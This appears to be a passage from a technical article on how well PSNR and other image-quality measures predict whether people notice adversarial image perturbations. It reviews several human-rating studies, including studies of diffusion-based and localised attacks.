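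Colour makes a similar difference. An RMSE of 8 levels over all three colours can come from changing only green, or only blue, by 8 × √3 ≈ 13.9 levels. With the usual brightness weights, the green change alters brightness by 8.1 levels and the blue change by 1.6.

Texture also hides changes, and *VIP* noted that its perturbations show more in flat regions. In a photograph that is half sky and half grass, changing every value by 8 levels gives about 30 dB, and so does changing the sky by 2 levels and the grass by 11.1, since (2² + 11.1²)/2 ≈ 64. The second version leaves the sky almost clean. The texture-aware method in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* exploits this. At about 43.8 dB, its largest changes were about seven times as large as those of Yao's PGD attack, and the PSNR can't be used to tell which of the two is easier to see.

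Small movements are an extreme case of a low PSNR with little visible change. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, with the value 50 in its left half and 200 in its right half, and someone shifts the whole picture sideways by one pixel. Only one column changes, by 150 levels. The mean squared error is 150²/224 ≈ 100, and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. Hardly anyone would notice the shift without flicking between the two versions, yet the PSNR falls below a 30 dB minimum.

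### One attack or several

These gaps matter little when an evaluator varies the strength of one attack on one picture, because selecting a setting from a strength grid only requires PSNR to rank the versions by how altered they look. Multiplying a finished perturbation by a larger factor enlarges every change in the same places and colours, so the version with the lower PSNR will nearly always look more altered. An iterative attack may change its pattern as ε grows, but the ranking usually still holds.

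Treating the settings selected for different attacks as equally visible requires the stronger assumption that all kinds of perturbation are about equally visible at the same PSNR. PSNR is unreliable across different kinds of video, which is evidence against this assumption. In three later studies, people looked at attacked images.

### Ratings of 10,586 pairs of pictures

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, ran twelve attacks on 400 photographs at various strengths and kept the 10,586 attacked pictures that fooled the model. They recruited 60 observers and had 15 rate each picture beside its original. Observers first had five seconds to look for a difference. If they saw one easily, they rated it from 0 (very annoying) to just under 0.8 (visible but not annoying). If not, they could open a map of the differences in brightness and magnify them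 from 5 to 20 times. A difference that became visible when magnified 5 times scored 0.8, and one that was still invisible at 20 times scored 1.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues then compared the average ratings with various measures. They also trained their own measure, A2SM, a neural network that compares the two pictures and gives more weight to the areas that people are likely to notice. In the table, the linear correlation indicates how closely the values follow a straight line, and the rank correlation how well they put the pictures in the right order:

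| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.741 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.292 | 0.657 |
| AHIQ (a neural network), published version | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on these ratings | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| A2SM, trained on ordinary distortions | 0.873 | 0.875 |
| A2SM, trained on these ratings | 0.984 | 0.978 |

PSNR correlated with the ratings better than SSIM did and far better than the ℓ∞ norm, which supports setting a minimum PSNR rather than a shared pixel limit. PSNR and the ℓ2 norm have the same rank correlation because all the pictures were the same size, which makes each measure a fixed function of the other. PSNR has the higher linear correlation, so the ratings are closer to a linear function of PSNR than of the ℓ2 norm.

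The trained networks did best, but only after training on ratings of the same twelve attacks. When trained on TID2013, a collection of 24 ordinary distortions, A2SM was no better than PSNR. The published version of AHIQ was much worse. With a new kind of attack, an evaluator would be using networks that weren't trained on ratings of it, so they can't be expected to reach 0.984.

Two features of the study inflate the correlations. First, the top fifth of the scale records how much magnification a difference needs to be seen, which is close to a direct measure of pixel changes and so suits PSNR. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues considered only the easily visible perturbations, the existing measures did worse, although a narrower range of ratings by itself lowers correlations. Second, their rule for outliers, as printed, discards every rating more than 1.96 standard errors from the mean. With 15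 observers that is about half a standard deviation, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, the rule would discard around 60% of them.

Even with a rank correlation of 0.885, PSNR can put particular pictures in the wrong order. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show a picture altered by FGSM with ε = 0.04, which has a PSNR of 28.35 dB, and the same picture after an attack that also shifts pixels slightly, which has a PSNR of 27.36 dB. The second has an RMSE about 12% higher, but observers rated it 0.58, or slightly annoying, and the FGSM picture 0.33, or annoying. A minimum of 28 dB would accept the FGSM picture, which observers found more annoying, and reject the other.

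PSNR did much worse on PIPAL, another collection in the same paper, where its rank correlation was 0.255. PIPAL contains 40 types of distortion, including the output of programs that restore damaged pictures. PSNR does relatively well on adversarial noise and is likely to do worse on attacks that redraw a picture.

### With and without the original

Many people who might catch an attack never see the original picture. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters, using 30,369 judgements from computer science students on pictures from 20 attacks. One group saw each attacked picture beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three unaltered samples from the same collection, then marked single pictures as benign or suspicious. A third group did the same without samples.

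Half of the attacks were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model so that it responds to a trigger. The trigger may be a small patch, a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture, so the study covers a much wider range of changes than noise. The shares of pictures that people flagged include:

| Picture | PSNR | Beside the original | With samples | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
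| Carlini–Wagner attack | 44.3 dB | 23.3% | | |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 33.6 dB | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Square patch | 19.0 dB | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 12.6 dB | 98.6% | 33% to 39% | 33% to 39% |
| Unaltered | | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

WaNet has more than three times the RMSE of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but people noticed it only slightly more often when the original was shown alongside. When people were given samples, they noticed WaNet least often of all the attacks. The Instagram filter has an RMSE of 60 levels and a PSNR 6 dB below that of the patch. Almost everyone spotted both when the original was shown alongside. Without the original, people accepted about two thirds of the filtered pictures but almost none of the patched ones, presumably because they are used to filtered photographs.

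*Hide and Seek* also compares 24 measures with these rates, attack by attack. The rank correlations for PSNR and SSIM are negative because higher values mean less change:

| Attacks and condition | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, beside the original | −0.82 | −0.77 | 0.78 |
| All attacks, with samples | −0.59 | −0.58 | 0.64 |
| All attacks, with neither | −0.48 | −0.50 | 0.59 |
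| Noise attacks, with samples | −0.80 | −0.77 | 0.81 |
| Noise attacks, with neither | −0.75 | −0.70 | 0.75 |

PSNR predicts detection well when people can see the original image. Without the original, it still does so if all the attacks add noise, but it becomes unreliable when the comparison mixes noise with patches, filters and warping. The accuracy of LPIPS drops less in that case, but it is still far from dependable.

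For the noise attacks, the rank correlation with the ℓ∞ norm was only 0.05 with samples and 0.04 without. This is partly due to the design, since six of the twelve noise attacks shared a pixel limit of 8/255 and had practically the same norm. The norm therefore can't rank those six by visibility, and comparing attacks by a shared pixel limit has the same problem.

With a pixel limit of 8/255, FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack had average PSNRs between 30.4 and 32.8 dB. People noticed the noise-based evasion attacks in 62% of cases when they saw the original beside the attacked image, and in 49% with samples. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that this limit is too high for changes to go unnoticed. A 30 dB threshold therefore doesn't ensure that attacks are imperceptible.

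The same attack had similar PSNRs on all six image datasets, but its visibility varied. Noise was harder to see in detailed photographs from ImageNet than in computer-generated digits on plain backgrounds. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers displayed the images. They shrank the photographs slightly and enlarged the small images fourfold, which made each altered pixel in the small images bigger on the screen.

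Liu, Li and colleagues also report that people without samples caught more attacks than people with them, 67.9% against 62.2%, and argue that unfamiliarity with the data does not help attacks go unnoticed. But people without samples also flagged more of the unaltered pictures, 23.7% against 12.5%. The gap between the rates for attacked and unaltered pictures was about 44 percentage points without samples and 50 with them, which suggests that people without samples were more suspicious of all the pictures and slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart.

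### Diffusion-based attacks

The clearest reversal involves attacks that use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, showed eight people single pictures and asked whether each was original or modified. The study used 50 unaltered pictures and 50 from each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, and LTA, the team's own attack, alters the compressed version of a picture that such a model works on. The PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS values below are for attacks computed on ResNet-50:

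| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 26.9 dB | 0.765 | 0.232 | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM | 25.9 dB | 0.718 | 0.323 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 23.3 dB | 0.757 | 0.124 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 22.3 dB | 0.742 | 0.235 | 19.0% |
| Unaltered | | | | 91.5% |

P2FA had the highest PSNR, and people noticed it most often. DiffAttack had an RMSE about 50% higher than P2FA, yet people took more than half of its pictures for originals. A threshold of 25 dB would keep both pixel attacks and exclude the attack that people noticed least, and one of 30 dB would exclude all four attacks.

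Only eight people took part, and Shaar and colleagues call the result a directional signal. The percentages are consistent with 400 answers per attack, which means every person judged every picture. If so, the gap between 57% and 19% is far too large to be chance, while GI-FGSM and LTA differ by a single answer. Shaar and colleagues don't say which model they used to compute the attacks for these pictures. But DiffAttack has a lower PSNR than both pixel attacks on all three of their models, so the reversal holds whichever model it was.

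Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, measured an average PSNR of 22.5 dB for DiffAttack across nine source models, but did not ask people to judge the pictures. Their figure agrees well with the 22.6 to 23.3 dB of Shaar and colleagues. The other diffusion-based attacks that edit a given photograph ranged from about 18 to 24.5 dB.

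Much of this distortion comes from compressing and decoding the picture, not from the changes that fool a classifier. Stable Diffusion, the model behind several of these attacks, compresses a picture and later decodes the result back into pixels. When Shaar and colleagues did only this, without any attack, the PSNR fell to 26.0 dB, an RMSE of 12.8 levels. An attack that passes its pictures through this decoder will therefore usually fall below a 30 dB minimum at every setting on its strength grid.

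PSNR also barely changes with the strength of some of these attacks. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of queries that one of their attacks made to the target model per step, the model's average accuracy fell from 21.3% to 12.1%, but the PSNR stayed at about 23.3 dB. A minimum PSNR cannot limit the strength of such an attack.

One possible remedy is to decode the attacked and unattacked versions, subtract the second from the first, and add the difference to the original photograph. This removes most of the decoder's own error from the perturbation. The evaluator would then have to measure the success rate again, because the attack optimised a different picture.

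A nominal pixel limit is no better as a control here. LTA has a stated limit of 16/255, which would guarantee a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB if enforced, but its average PSNR was 22.3 dB, so many values must have changed by more than 16 levels. The attack penalises changes above the limit but doesn't clip them, and its success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

LTA also puts most of its changes into broad, smooth patterns. People detected these changes as often as GI-FGSM's finer noise, although LTA's RMSE was about 50% higher. Smooth changes may therefore be less visible than fine noise at the same squared error, but people still noticed them.

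Some attacks don't start from an original picture. NatADiff, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues include in their comparison, creates a new picture from the name of an object. They compared each result with a different picture of the same kind of object and obtained a PSNR of 9.1 dB. That number measures how much two unrelated pictures differ, so it can't be compared with a threshold. Another attack, ACA, added a second aircraft to a photograph. A viewer without the original might see nothing wrong, but the attack changed what the picture shows, so an evaluator has to decide whether to allow that.

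### Changes in one region

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to a central region of each of 50 photographs. They describe the regions as 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels. However, FGSM's average change fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which fits regions spanning 75%, 50% and 25% of the picture's height and width, or 56%, 25% and 6% of its area.

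Their PSNR results are hard to use. The abstract reports higher PSNRs for localised attacks, the text reports lower ones for PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and the changes in the table are practically zero. Yet FGSM's PSNR should rise by about 12 dB when it alters a sixteenth of the area at the same strength. The average changes allow a rough estimate for PGD instead, if the changes inside the region keep the same spread in proportion to their average:

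| Side of the region | Area | Average change, whole picture | Average change, inside the region (computed) | PSNR (computed) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | −21% | 1.4 times | −0.5 dB | 100% |
| 50% | 25% | −43% | 2.3 times | −1.2 dB | 84% |
| 25% | 6% | −70% | 4.7 times | −1.5 dB | 36% |

By this estimate, PSNR falls slightly as the region shrinks, because PGD makes up for the lost area with larger changes. Reddy and Gujral take the smaller average change as a sign that the noise is harder to see, but they did not test this with human viewers. Inside the smallest region, the changes were almost five times as large as before.

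How easily people notice a concentrated change depends on the size of the changed region. In *Hide and Seek*, patches were the easiest triggers to spot, at 92.7% when shown beside the original, but the smallest patches were harder to find in large photographs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that attacks on a few pixels are often more noticeable than attacks on the whole picture, because each altered pixel changes so much. This agrees with the opening example, in which the square with changes of 80 levels stands out.

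### Measures that attacks can fool

Since LPIPS picked out DiffAttack when PSNR did not, an evaluator might prefer to set the threshold in LPIPS. The main objection is that attackers can target a learned measure just as they target a classifier, and researchers have already attacked both LPIPS and VMAF.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested whether an attack could raise scores on their own metric, A2SM. They took pictures that FGSM had already altered and ran FGSM again to raise the score. The second change was limited to 0.005, or about 1.3 levels, which was too small to make much difference to how the pictures looked. The average score still rose by 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the strength of the original attack. For pictures with an original ε of 0.04, it rose by 0.165, enough to move a score of 0.33 from "annoying" to "slightly annoying". Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using A2SM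 only to judge finished pictures, not to guide an attack.

Nobody can raise a PSNR in this way, because the only way to increase it is to reduce the squared error. An attack can still meet the threshold and look bad, for instance by putting all its changes in the sky. There is also no agreed replacement for PSNR. *Hide and Seek* found that none of its 24 measures predicted what people notice for all attacks, and it considers tests with people the gold standard.

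### Selecting by PSNR and checking with people

A sensible compromise is to set each attack's strength by PSNR and also report SSIM, LPIPS and a small human check. If all the attacks add noise, LPIPS predicts detection about as well as PSNR does, and the three measures will mostly agree, so the extra ones add little. If the comparison includes filters, warping or a diffusion model, the measures may disagree, which is a useful warning that attacks with equal PSNR may not be equally visible.

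SSIM is a weaker guide to visibility than LPIPS. In the test by Shaar and colleagues, P2FA scored better than DiffAttack on SSIM, as it did on PSNR, although people caught P2FA far more often. LPIPS correctly placed DiffAttack first, by a wide margin, but it placed GI-FGSM last even though people caught P2FA more often than GI-FGSM.

As with the threshold itself, the evaluator should choose the measure that selects the settings before seeing any success rates.

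The human check should show the originals for comparison only if the intended audience would have them, since their presence alone raised detection of the Instagram filter from less than 40% to 98.6%. It should also include unaltered pictures, because a 33% detection rate is weak evidence that a change is visible if people also flag 24% of unaltered pictures.

With 200 answers for each of two attacks, the standard error of the difference between their detection rates is about 5 percentage points, so the difference has to be about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance, and more if the answers come from only a few people. If one attack is clearly more visible at the same PSNR, the evaluator can still report both success rates but should give the detection rates alongside them.

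People recruited online may give unreliable answers. Liu, Li and colleagues first sent 200 questionnaires to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire contained two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of the pairs of each kind different, which is close to random, so the researchers turned to students instead.
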